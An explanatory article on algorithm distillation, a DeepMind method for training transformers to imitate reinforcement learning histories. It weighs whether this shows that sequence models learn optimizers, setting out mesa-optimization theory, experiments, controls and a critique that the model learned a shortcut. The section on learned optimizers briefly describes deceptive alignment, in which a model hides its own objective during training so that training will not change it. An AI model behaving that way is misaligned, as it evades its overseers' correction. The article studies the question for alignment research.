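# Algorithm distillation as evidence that sequence models learn optimizers

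## Algorithm distillation and the idea of a learned optimizer

Algorithm distillation (AD) is a method for training a neural network to reproduce how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it at DeepMind in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded reinforcement learning agents on many tasks, from their first clumsy attempts to their last competent ones, and trained a transformer to predict what each agent did next. They then froze the transformer's parameters and gave it new tasks, and its scores still rose from one attempt to the next.

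A network that improves while its parameters stay fixed seems to contain a learning procedure. This interested researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Since 2019 they had discussed, mostly in theory, whether training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. AD looked to some of them like the first example. Whether it is one depends on what happens inside the network and on what "optimizer" means.

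### Reinforcement learning, and learning without weight changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. The environment then moves to a new state. An episode is a run of steps from a starting point to an end. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, Σ γ^t r_t, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the return.

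Dark Room, one of the environments that Laskin and colleagues used, is a small example with all of these parts. It is a nine-by-nine grid with one goal square. The agent starts each episode in the middle and has 20 steps, on each of which it can move in one of four directions or stay put. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal, so its observation leaves out part of the state. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Each goal position defines a different task, which gives a family of 81 tasks.

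In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The standard method, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each weight would affect some measure of error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are usually pieces of text, but they can also be observations, actions and rewards. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position use information from relevant earlier positions. The network's context is the stretch of sequence it can process at once.

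Transformers brought a second sense of "learning" into common use. A trained language model, given a few worked examples of a task, will often handle the next case correctly without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to the in-weights learning that gradient descent does. Laskin and colleagues further distinguish between learning from examples that a person has put in the prompt and learning from the model's own trial and error. The latter is called in-context reinforcement learning when the feedback is reward. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the sizeable literature on the subject. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) gives an explicitly operational definition, in which a model with fixed parameters uses its interaction history to infer hidden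 structure in the task and to choose better actions later. The definition does not specify how the network does this.

### The training recipe

AD begins with a source algorithm, the reinforcement learning algorithm that the transformer is meant to imitate. The experimenters draw a task at random, use the source algorithm to train a new agent on it until the agent stops improving, and save every observation, action and reward in order. This record is one learning history. They repeat the process for N tasks; Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories for each of their dark-room environments and 4,000 for a maze with a first-person view. The histories don't include the source agent's weights, gradients or internal estimates, so the transformer can learn about the learning process only from the agent's behaviour.

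The next stage is ordinary supervised learning. Write h_t for the history up to step t:

h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, o_t, a_t, r_t)

where o, a and r are observations, actions and rewards. The transformer P_θ, with weights θ, receives the history up to the previous step together with the current observation, and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts θ to minimize

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

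where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps of each history. Every term is the penalty for one prediction. Dark Room has five actions, so a model that spreads its bets evenly pays −log 0.2, about 1.61, at each step, while a model that puts 0.9 on the action the source agent actually took pays about 0.11. Reward appears in this formula only as part of the input. The transformer gains nothing by reaching a goal, and it pays for failing to predict a blunder just as it pays for failing to predict a good move.

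Whole histories are too long to process because the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence length. Laskin and colleagues therefore train on windows of consecutive steps, cut at random from the histories and long enough to cover several episodes. A source agent's policy barely changes within an episode but improves across episodes, so a short window would show the policy without its improvement. The Decision Transformer, an earlier sequence model, also learned from the records of agents in training, but Laskin and colleagues point out that its Atari experiments used windows of 10 to 17 steps in games that can last for thousands. To predict well over a longer window, a model has to infer both how good the agent currently is and how it will behave after learning a little more. Laskin and colleagues call this learned ability a policy improvement operator. Their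 control condition, expert distillation (ED), keeps the same model and context length but trains only on data from fully trained experts, which contains no improvement.

At test time the experimenters freeze the weights and give the model a task it has not trained on, with an empty context and no demonstrations. The model picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all of this enters the context, which drops the oldest steps when it is full. If training has gone as intended, a context full of poor episodes leads the model to produce a somewhat better one, because it resembles the early part of a learning history, where somewhat better episodes tended to come next. The new episode then enters the context and helps the model improve again. Returns did rise on most of the tasks Laskin and colleagues tried, from a ten-armed bandit (a choice among ten slot machines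 with unknown payouts) to the maze, but rising returns do not by themselves establish that this process caused the improvement.

The paper says that AD learns "a more data-efficient RL algorithm" than its source, and it defines an algorithm as a policy that depends on a long history. This policy is a function P: H ∪ O → Δ(A) that maps histories and observations to probability distributions over actions, where "long" means long enough to span learning updates, for instance several episodes. The definition is very broad because it specifies only inputs and outputs. A procedure that computes gradients satisfies it, as do an enormous lookup table and the rule "go back to the last square that gave a reward". A transformer with a context of several episodes therefore learns an algorithm in this sense almost by construction, so the interesting question is which algorithm it learns.

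More recent work shows that AD's training method depends little on how the source algorithm works. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must keep some cost, such as collisions with obstacles, within a budget. They replaced the source algorithm with a teacher of their own design. In a version of Dark Room with hidden obstacles, the teacher searches until it finds its first reward, then takes the shortest route it knows that has incurred no cost so far. This rule has no gradient step, but the transformer still trains on the teacher's histories with the same action-prediction loss. They also note that researchers often explain this kind of adaptation as a reinforcement learning algorithm running in the network's forward pass, the single computation from input to output.

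AD differs from two related methods in what it trains a model to do. RL², which Duan and co-authors published in 2016, trains a recurrent network to maximize total reward over several episodes of a task, so the network has to learn to explore because exploration increases that total. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, is trained to predict the optimal action for a task from a record of interactions with it. AD trains a model to imitate a learner, including its mistakes, without directly optimizing reward or using optimal actions as labels.

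### What a learned optimizer would be

The hypothesis that made AD interesting to alignment researchers comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches the space of possible weights, as does a chess program that compares lines of play. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching for a shape that works. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the computation it performs, so good results alone do not make it one. Other writers define optimization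 by its effects, and the choice of definition matters a good deal for AD.

Training a network may then involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select weights. If the trained network also performs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who offer "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta", caution that the learned optimizer is the network itself, considered as an algorithm, and not a smaller agent inside it. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from watching the system act. Everything has a behavioural objective, including the bottle cap, but the bottle cap has no mesa-objective because it doesn't perform a search.

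Why would gradient descent ever build such a thing? Their main argument turns on the variety of tasks. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of this budget, and the rest goes into preparing behaviour in advance, spread over all N versions. Each version then benefits from

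(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the best choice of x maximizes this sum. As N grows, advance preparation yields less and less per version, while run-time search pays in full every time. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N: more search is worth building until one further bit of it costs N bits of training effort. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, which it is. It does cut both ways for AD, though. Training on many tasks should favour a learned search, but only if the tasks really need different policies. Tic-tac-toe, their own example, gives training no reason to build one because a few simple rules already play it perfectly.

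One safety worry is that a system might end up running a powerful optimization procedure that nobody intended. Another is that its mesa-objective need not match the base objective, because training only requires the two to agree on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would score perfectly in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, however, an agent that seeks red things would skilfully navigate to the furniture. Getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective is the inner alignment problem. An extreme failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own objective recognizes that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change that objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists*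 (2026) extends the point beyond reinforcement learning to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word.

Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP why he and his co-authors had tied the definition to a model's internals. A model that searches for actions and one that has only learned good heuristics can behave identically on every training task but differently on a new one, so watching their behavior during training cannot show which is which. He thought that most networks of the day did not search internally. According to the 2019 paper, the closest existing cases were RL² and a similar system by Wang and co-authors, but Hubinger conceded in the interview that nobody could look inside a model like RL² well enough to see whether it was searching.

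AD appeared the following year and showed similar behaviour with a simpler training objective. Its transformer predicts the next action in a recorded sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, so a learned optimizer here would suggest that prediction alone can produce one. In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post, Sam Marks writes that many people he knew reacted strongly to the AD paper. He was also shocked at first because it seemed to offer strong evidence of "a mesa-optimizer in the wild", but he changed his mind after reading it more closely.

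### Five claims and four readings

The statement that AD produced a learned optimizer combines several claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

1. *Behaviour improves in context.* With its weights fixed, the network earns more reward as its context fills. A plot of return against episodes can settle this.
2. *A learning procedure general across tasks produces the improvement.* The same computation would also serve on tasks that differ from the training tasks in more than a detail such as the position of a goal. Testing this takes tasks from outside the family, or a look at the mechanism.
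3. *That procedure optimizes an internally represented objective.* This is the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, and behaviour alone cannot establish it. A network could apply a general and effective rule for updating its policy without ever comparing candidates against a goal.
4. *The objective differs from the training objective.* This is the inner alignment worry.
5. *Such a system arises without being trained for.* This is the worry about unintended optimization.

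In AD, the base objective is to predict the source agent's actions accurately. A network that searched internally for rewarding actions would be pursuing a different objective, but reward is what its designers wanted, so a mismatch between the two objectives is not in itself a sign of trouble. The analogue of the red doors would be a network that pursued something correlated with reward in the training tasks, and kept pursuing it even when the correlation broke down.

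The claim that optimizers arise without being asked for is about how a system came to be, and it could be false of AD even if the first four claims were true. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which optimization is the assigned task. AD is trained on records of optimizers at work, and its stated purpose is to distil them.

There are four interpretations of the result. The first is that training has put a real reinforcement learning algorithm into the transformer's weights, one that explores, works out which actions earned the reward and carries over to new tasks. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) at least proves that a simplified transformer block can carry out updates of this type. Marks instead suspects that the network learned a shortcut, roughly "if an earlier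 episode ended in reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander". The third interpretation is Bayesian: the network infers which task from a familiar family it faces, so what looks like learning is the network narrowing down its guess. The fourth is that the network may well contain a learner, but successful imitation of learners would produce one anyway, so AD provides little evidence about whether optimizers arise without being trained for.

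Some of these readings can be true together. The imitation reading concerns the fifth claim and is compatible with any of the other three. In Dark Room, the shortcut and the Bayesian inference are nearly the same, because the goal never moves between episodes, so a single reward eliminates 80 of the 81 possible tasks and the best strategy is then to return to the square that gave the reward.

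## The case that the transformer learned a reinforcement learning algorithm

Laskin and colleagues argue that to predict an agent's late actions as well as its early ones, a transformer has to predict how experience changes the agent's policy, and that this ability is the policy improvement operator. Suppose the transformer's context holds four episodes in which a source agent wandered around Dark Room and reached the goal once, and the transformer now has to predict the fifth. The agent has updated its weights in the meantime and goes towards the goal more often. If the transformer predicts that the agent will act exactly as before, it will put too little probability on moves towards the goal. It would repeat this mistake throughout the history, and each mistake would increase its loss.

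Part of this argument has an exact form, which Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive. Write x_t for the history so far together with the current observation, φ for the source algorithm and π for the trained model. Averaged over tasks and histories, the AD loss is a cross-entropy, and it is lowest when

π(a_t | x_t) = P_φ(a_t | x_t)

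for every context x_t that the source algorithm can produce on the training tasks. The right-hand side is the probability that the source takes action a_t after x_t.

Some source algorithms choose their actions from the recorded history alone. For these, the right-hand side is the algorithm's own rule, and a perfectly trained transformer would act exactly as the algorithm does. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), the source algorithm in the bandit experiment, comes close to this. For each arm, it adds the average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks as it pulls the arm more often, then pulls the arm with the highest total. The history contains everything needed to compute these totals. The source algorithm in the dark rooms, Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), also uses information that is not in the history. It runs many copies of an agent in parallel and pools their experience in one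 shared network. An agent's next action depends on that network's weights, which depend on random starting values and the experience of all the other copies. Without this information, the transformer can at best average over what it might have been. Ma and colleagues interpret the average as inference about the task, which is the Bayesian reading.

The equation is also limited to contexts that can occur in training. If the experimenters hold out a goal square, no training history contains a reward on that square, so two models could fit the training data equally well and react quite differently to the new reward. The argument therefore makes it plausible that the transformer learns to improve, but only experiments can establish that it does so on tasks it has never seen.

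### Four kinds of task

Laskin and colleagues chose environments with many tasks, observations that do not reveal which task the agent faces, and episodes short enough for several to fit into the context. They looked for three abilities they expect of a reinforcement learning algorithm: exploration, credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward) and generalization to new tasks.

Laskin and colleagues' simplest test is a bandit with ten arms and 100 trials. In the training tasks, the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. In the test tasks, it was under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. On new tasks of the training type, algorithm distillation (AD) learned reliably, as did RL², which trains a network directly for reward. Expert distillation beat random play but did not learn. When the reward moved to the even arms, only AD still learned, and it did nearly as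 well as the bandit algorithm UCB.

This is probably the best evidence in the paper that AD copies a procedure. A preference for odd arms raises the reward in training, so training RL² encourages it. UCB treats all arms alike until their payouts differ, so a transformer that imitates it well should not have that preference. The transformer behaved like UCB, even though favouring odd arms would have earned more reward on the training tasks. The result is limited because even arms held the reward in about one training task in twenty, so they were not entirely new to the model, and because UCB is much simpler than the algorithms that trained agents in the other environments.

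In Dark Room, the agent gets a reward for every step it spends on the goal square, so the best policy is to go straight there and stay. A harder version enlarges the room to 17 by 17, which gives 289 squares instead of 81, and gives the reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the room is nine by nine again, and the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. It has 50 steps, and each episode starts from a random square. With 81 positions for the key and 81 for the door, there are 6,561 possible tasks, and the transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them.

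Watermaze, the last environment, is a three-dimensional arena that the agent sees as images. The arena contains a hidden platform, and the agent can remember its location only by the coloured patterns on the walls. The platform can be anywhere, so there are infinitely many tasks. The source algorithm here was a version of DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, with 16 copies of the agent running in parallel.

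Laskin and colleagues trained five transformers per environment, each from a different random seed, and ran each on 20 test seeds, for 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze. AD's returns rose in all of these environments. They used RL², trained for a billion steps in the environment, as a rough upper bound. Although AD had trained only on recordings, it matched RL²'s final returns in the dark rooms and came within 13% of them in Watermaze.

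Of the three abilities, generalization has the firmest support, because in Dark Key-to-Door AD came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it. For exploration, Laskin and colleagues point to the large room, where almost every reward in a history is zero and the model still finds the goal and returns to it. They infer credit assignment because the model increases its total reward per episode even though it receives only the reward for each step, never the total. That inference is weaker, because in all of these rooms the model receives each reward at the place that earns it, and it even gets a reward for the key at once instead of only when the door opens. A task in which an early action brings a reward only much later, with nothing to mark it at the time, would have been a harder test. The argument that the model learned a shortcut starts from this weakness.

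The basic effect has appeared in more than one laboratory and with more than one source algorithm. Ma and colleagues trained AD on histories from PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method, using 90% of the Dark Room goals, and AD again improved on the remaining 10%. In their Dark Key-to-Door runs, AD earned less reward than two methods that receive extra information, either optimal actions or a target return. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the source algorithm AD imitated.

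### What the controls rule out

ED differs from AD only in its training data. If a long context, many tasks and rewards in the input were enough to produce in-context reinforcement learning, ED would learn in context too. In Dark Room, its larger version and Watermaze, ED's returns stayed flat or fell. In Dark Key-to-Door they rose slightly because the random starting square sometimes puts the agent next to the key.

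The comparison shows that the training data matter, but it doesn't show whether improvement across episodes is the reason. A finished expert goes straight to the goal, so ED's training data contain no examples of an agent searching, and Laskin and colleagues give this as the reason ED fails. AD's data both include searching and order the episodes from worse to better. Training on the same episodes in shuffled order would have separated the effects of these two differences, but Laskin and colleagues did not run that control.

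They did vary the length of the context. If the model improved by some means that did not depend on earlier episodes, a short context would do. In fact the first signs of in-context learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, and AD needed two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal procedure. Even a context of one episode reaches back across a boundary, since at the start of a new episode it still holds most of the last one. (The preprint is inconsistent about where this test took place. Laskin and colleagues name Dark Room in the text and Dark Key-to-Door in the caption of the figure. Four episodes are 80 steps in the former and 200 in the latter.)

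The context is therefore the only place where the model can keep what it has learned about a task. An ordinary agent accumulates thousands of episodes in its weights, whereas AD has only a few recent episodes, and the behaviour in them must carry all its progress forward. A commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* objected that this suffices only for extremely simple tasks. Ma and colleagues showed this dependence on context in a bandit experiment. They let the model pull arms 50 times, inserted a stretch of random actions with zero reward, and then let it continue on the same bandit. An AD model with a short context window lost its earlier experience during the interruption and had to explore again. A model with a longer window coped with an interruption of 50 steps, the length it had seen in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200.

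The returns might rise because the model follows a fixed script, acting like a beginner when its context is empty and like an expert some set number of steps later. As another control, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with stretches of the source algorithm's histories on held-out tasks, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert play, and let the model continue in Dark Room. ED improved a little and then stayed at about the level of the agent in its context. AD improved on every one of these policies until it was optimal or nearly so, and it got there sooner when the starting policy was better. A fixed script would not adjust to the starting point in this way, but an improvement operator should, because it acts on whatever policy the context contains. The experiment can't distinguish an operator that improves policies in general from one that finds the goal in the recorded steps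 and heads for it, since a half-trained agent's record usually includes some visits to the goal.

The clearest result came when Laskin and colleagues trained separate models on different numbers of Dark Key-to-Door tasks and tested them all on the same set of tasks for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | In-context learning on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some, with poor performance overall |
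| 1,212 or 2,424 | The best performance |

The two largest sets cover about 18% and 37% of all 6,561 tasks. A model that had memorized a route for each training task would be useless on most of the others, so memorized routes cannot explain the good scores. With only 18 tasks, the transformer could probably lower its loss by learning 18 sets of positions, and it apparently did something similar, since nothing it learned carried over to other tasks. The effect of adding tasks is in the direction that the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts, in which preparation for particular tasks becomes less effective than computation at run time as the number of tasks grows. But a rule that works for any position of a key and a door in a nine-by-nine room would produce the same pattern, and such a rule may be far less than a general learning algorithm.

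### Learning faster than the source

AD improved in far fewer episodes than the algorithm it was trained to copy because of how Laskin and colleagues recorded the training data. The source algorithm, A3C, ran with 100 actors, which are copies of the agent that play at the same time. By the time one actor had played ten episodes, the shared network had learned from about a thousand. Each actor's record was saved separately, so ten episodes in a record show the improvement that came from a thousand. A transformer that improves at the same pace as the record will therefore improve as much in ten episodes.

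Thinning the training histories can make algorithm distillation (AD) learn faster than its source algorithm, even when the source has only one actor. Laskin and colleagues ran a single-actor A3C agent on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept every tenth episode. The resulting 200-episode histories went from beginner to expert ten times as fast. AD trained on these histories learned much faster than the original A3C agent.

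This is evidence against the idea that the transformer copies A3C's update rule. A3C computes each gradient step from particular episodes, and the transformer's context leaves out most of them, either those of 99 out of 100 actors or nine of every ten from the single actor. If the transformer ran the same updates on the few episodes it has, it would improve at roughly A3C's original slow rate. It must be learning more from each episode than A3C does, by some other method.

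The transformer also starts with an advantage over A3C, which begins every task with random weights and has to learn that the room has walls and that the goal stays where it is. The transformer has already trained on thousands of histories from the same task family, and in the single-actor experiment its source agents played about four million episodes to produce them. Laskin and colleagues' claim that AD learns a more data-efficient algorithm applies to a new task after those histories have been generated and the transformer has been trained on them. Even then, the source algorithm reaches a slightly higher final level, though it needs a separate set of weights for each task, while AD uses one set for all tasks.

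The transformer's size is another reason to doubt that it learned a literal copy of A3C. It has four layers and represents each token with 64 numbers. The A3C agents in the dark rooms used networks with three layers and 128 hidden units, or well over ten thousand weights. To simulate A3C step by step, the transformer would have to represent such a network in its activations, compute gradients for it and apply them. A compressed version of this update may be possible, but a full simulation seems implausible in a model this small.

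However, AD does seem to inherit more from its source algorithm than a tendency to return to rewarding squares. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, note that transformers which imitate reinforcement learning algorithms also inherit their suboptimal behaviour, mainly because those algorithms update gradually. This supports Laskin and colleagues, since slow improvement is what we would expect from a model that imitates a gradual learner, but not from one that had learned only to return to wherever it last found a reward. The experiments with thinned histories also support them, because changing the pace of improvement in the data changed the model's pace. The most defensible version of the claim is therefore that the transformer learned how improvement proceeds in the training histories, including its speed, and found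 its own way of computing the next step.

### Improvement without a learner in the data

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the record has to come from a reinforcement learning algorithm. It replaced the source algorithm with a demonstrator that is given the goal's location. At each step, the demonstrator makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise moves towards the goal. Each record starts at ε = 1, where every move is random, and ε is lowered step by step to 0. The record looks like a learning history, but the demonstrator doesn't learn. It improves because ε falls on a schedule, whether or not it has ever reached the goal.

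A transformer with AD's training objective still learned in context from these records. Zisman and colleagues trained it on 65 goals in Dark Room and tested it on the other 16, and its returns rose on the unseen goals. They also rose on new tasks in Dark Key-to-Door. The researchers then stopped reducing the noise partway, so that the data never contained good play. In Dark Room, the best behaviour in the data had an average return of 6.36, about 40% of the optimum, and the transformer reached 14.08. It reached 1.74 in Dark Key-to-Door, compared with 1.0 in the data, and 0.92 in Watermaze, compared with 0.52. Ordinary imitation of the same demonstrators did not generalize to unseen tasks.

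This weakens a step in the original argument. A model must anticipate improvement to predict late actions, but that improvement can come from any process that orders behaviour from worse to better. In the noise-generated records, rewards did not cause the demonstrator to improve, so the transformer cannot have learned from those records how rewards cause improvement in a source agent. It could learn that later moves head for a fixed place and that a reward reveals where that place is. AD's returns in the same rooms are therefore weaker evidence for a distilled reinforcement learning algorithm than they first appear, because a model can achieve about the same returns without one.

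Real learning histories may still teach a model something that artificial records do not. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two kinds of data in a version of Dark Room with safety costs. The model trained on artificial records, which were generated with noise, generalized poorly to environments outside the training distribution. The paper attributes this to the records not reflecting the true dynamics of learning. The result comes from one environment, with a cost signal that the original rooms lack, but it suggests looking for a difference on tasks further from the training data, since both kinds of data do well on nearby tasks.

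The choice of network seems to matter less than the data. Laskin and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, on Dark Key-to-Door histories. It learned in context too, though consistently less well than the transformer. Transformers of every size they tried also learned in context, and deeper and wider ones did better. So AD does not require attention or a large model. Some training details did matter. Randomly hiding 30% to 50% of the input tokens gave the best results in one test, presumably because it kept the model from memorizing particular histories. In the 17-by-17 room, Laskin and colleagues also had to soften the training targets so that the model never became quite certain of the recorded action, which may have helped it to keep exploring.

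The ability also does not appear reliably. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, report that AD needs a lot of carefully prepared data and is unstable to train, because in-context learning can emerge during training and then fade. They built into the transformer an attention pattern that looks for earlier occurrences of the same short sequence, which cut the data needed for generalization in a key-and-door environment by a factor of up to 27. Evidently, a component that matches patterns in the recent past provides much of what these tasks require. Determining whether the original network learned a similar component by itself would require examining its internals.

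### What the authors did not test

Laskin and colleagues plotted which earlier steps the transformer attends to, but they did not trace how it gets from those steps to an action. Their evidence for a learned algorithm is therefore entirely behavioural. This is a large omission for the question of learned optimizers, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by whether it searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. Laskin and colleagues did not build a search into AD. They contrast it with the Trajectory Transformer, an earlier model that also predicts future states and rewards and then searches explicitly for actions with high predicted reward. AD only outputs the next action, and they say its pursuit of reward emerges from modelling the histories. They do not identify the computation responsible, and a search, a fixed update rule or a well-chosen heuristic could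 each produce the curves they report.

They also never gave the model a task with a different structure. The test goals were new, but the room, the available moves, the episode length and the meaning of a reward were the same as in training. Even the reversed bandit, the only test in which they deliberately shifted the distribution of tasks, was still a bandit with ten arms. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, attribute the narrow range of the early experiments to the computational demands of attention over long sequences, which restricted them to simple environments with short episodes. That explains why nobody tried AD on a long game, but it would have been easy to train a model on Dark Room and test it in Dark Key-to-Door, to reverse the effect of the movement commands, or to move the goal halfway through a run. Moving the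 goal would be especially informative because, as Run and Ding point out, a model trained on histories in which the task never changes may learn to keep repeating whatever earned a high return in the past. After the move, a reinforcement learning algorithm would eventually give up on the old goal square and search again, while a model that had learned only to return to that square would keep doing so.

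## The case that it learned a shortcut for one kind of task

In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, Marks first objects to what Laskin and colleagues count as a task. Tasks in Dark Room differ only in which square is the goal. Marks calls this an unusually narrow notion of a task and thinks the objection applies equally to their other experiments. An agent trained in Dark Room already knows everything about a new task except the goal's position, which it learns from the first reward.

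This is why Marks suspects that the transformer learned only to return to where a rewarded episode ended, and otherwise to move roughly at random. In Dark Room, episodes don't end at the goal, so the rule has to be "go back to the square that gave a reward, and stay". He allows that the model may also try a different part of the room after a failure, and may play worse when its context looks like a beginner's record. Even so, he would be surprised if these heuristics together were sophisticated enough to count as a mesa-optimizer.

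The rule also has to explain why expert distillation (ED) failed with the same context length. Marks points out that every episode in the expert data succeeds, so an ED model cannot learn to act differently when it gets no reward. He guesses that it picks a goal position it remembers from training and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward. Laskin and colleagues blame the lack of exploration in the expert data. Marks agrees, but he thinks the exploration AD learned is probably just imitation of an incompetent agent.

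His guess fits another of ED's results. When Laskin and colleagues filled its context with play from a half-trained agent, ED improved slightly and then stayed at about that level. An expert goes to the same square in each episode, so the rule "go where the earlier episodes went" predicts its moves well without using the rewards. A model that had learned this rule would continue whatever behavior was in its context, good or bad.

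### What the rule would earn in Dark Room

Neither Marks nor Laskin and colleagues work out how fast the rule should succeed, but the rules of the room allow an estimate. Along one axis, the nine squares are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves from the centre, an average of 20/9. With two axes, the mean distance from the centre to a random square is 40/9, or about 4.4 moves. A player that knows the goal spends those moves getting there and the rest of its 20 steps collecting rewards, for an average return of about 16. The exact figure is 16.5 if the move that reaches the goal earns a reward and 15.6 if it doesn't. In their noise-distillation experiments, Zisman and colleagues describe a return of 6.36 as 40% of the optimum, which also puts the optimum at about 16.

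Finding the goal takes longer. The agent starts on one square and can reach at most 20 new ones in an episode, so it needs at least four episodes to visit the other 80. Four are enough, because the squares around the centre divide into four blocks of four by five, each with a corner next to the centre, and the agent can snake through one block per episode. A player that searched this way would always know where the goal is by the end of the fourth episode and would score about 16 from the fifth onwards.

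A player that moves at random does much worse. It visits only about ten different squares in an episode, mostly the same ones near the centre each time. Roughly estimated, it reaches a given square next to the centre in nearly half of all episodes but a given corner in only one or two in a hundred, so a goal in the corner would stay hidden for dozens of episodes.

Laskin and colleagues ran AD for 1,000 episodes in Dark Room, and its average return kept rising well past the fourth episode. So AD does not search the way the snaking player does. This is some evidence against the claim that AD learned to explore efficiently, and it is consistent with Marks's "otherwise, move around".

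The slow climb is less informative about what AD does once it has found the goal, because the published curve averages 100 runs with different goals. Suppose the return in each run jumps from almost nothing to 16 once the agent finds the goal. Some runs will jump in the second episode and others in the sixtieth, so the average will rise smoothly. A learner that improves a little in every episode could produce the same average. Plotting individual runs, aligned at their first reward, would distinguish the two, but Laskin and colleagues report only averages.

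There is also reason to think that AD improves slowly because it imitates training histories in which improvement is slow, since thinning those histories made it faster. When Beaussant and Mounsif applied AD to continuous control, they found that thinning the histories too much made in-context learning unstable, while thinning them too little could make it less efficient. The simple rule of returning to the rewarded square can't explain any of this, because following it doesn't depend on the pace of improvement in the training data. Marks's refinement, in which the model plays worse when its context looks like a beginner's, can explain it. But that refinement also partly supports the claim made by Laskin and colleagues, because a model that estimates how far an agent has progressed and continues from there has learned part of what they mean by policy improvement.

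A commenter under Marks's post asked why a model that is supposed to imitate whole training runs is so bad at imitating bad play. The commenter offered two guesses. Copying the previous run may be such an easy heuristic that it skews the output towards success. Alternatively, good play may be more predictable than bad play, so any procedure that favours the model's most likely actions also favours good ones.

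The second guess may also explain how Zisman and colleagues' model outscored its noisy demonstrator in Dark Room. A model that takes the action it predicts is most probable leaves out the demonstrator's random moves and keeps the moves towards the goal. A model that sampled its actions from the demonstrator's probabilities would have kept the noise and scored no better.

### The rule in the other experiments

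In the larger version of Dark Room, with 289 squares, a perfect search would take at least 15 episodes of 20 steps. Laskin and colleagues do not give the context length for each experiment, but two to four episodes were enough where they tested it. With a context that short, the record of the first squares would be lost long before the model had tried them all. Unless its weights encode a fixed route, the model cannot search systematically and can do little better than wander. Once it finds the goal, the single reward in its context is enough to send it back. The shortcut fits this room at least as well as the small one.

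Dark Key-to-Door needs a longer rule. The agent has to go to the square that gave the first reward and then to the one that gave the second. If it knows where the key is but not the door, it has to fetch the key and wander from there. It must also remember whether it has collected the key in the current episode, because nothing in its observation shows this. Each episode starts on a random square, so the agent can't replay its last successful route and has to know where the key is and how to get there from anywhere in the room.

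This rule goes beyond Marks's original one, but it is still about fixed squares in a grid. AD's near-optimal scores here are also easier to get than they sound. The agent earns the full return of 2 if it reaches both squares within 50 steps, and the worst case, with the start, the key and the door in opposite corners, takes 32. A player that remembers both squares can therefore waste a third of its moves and still get the maximum.

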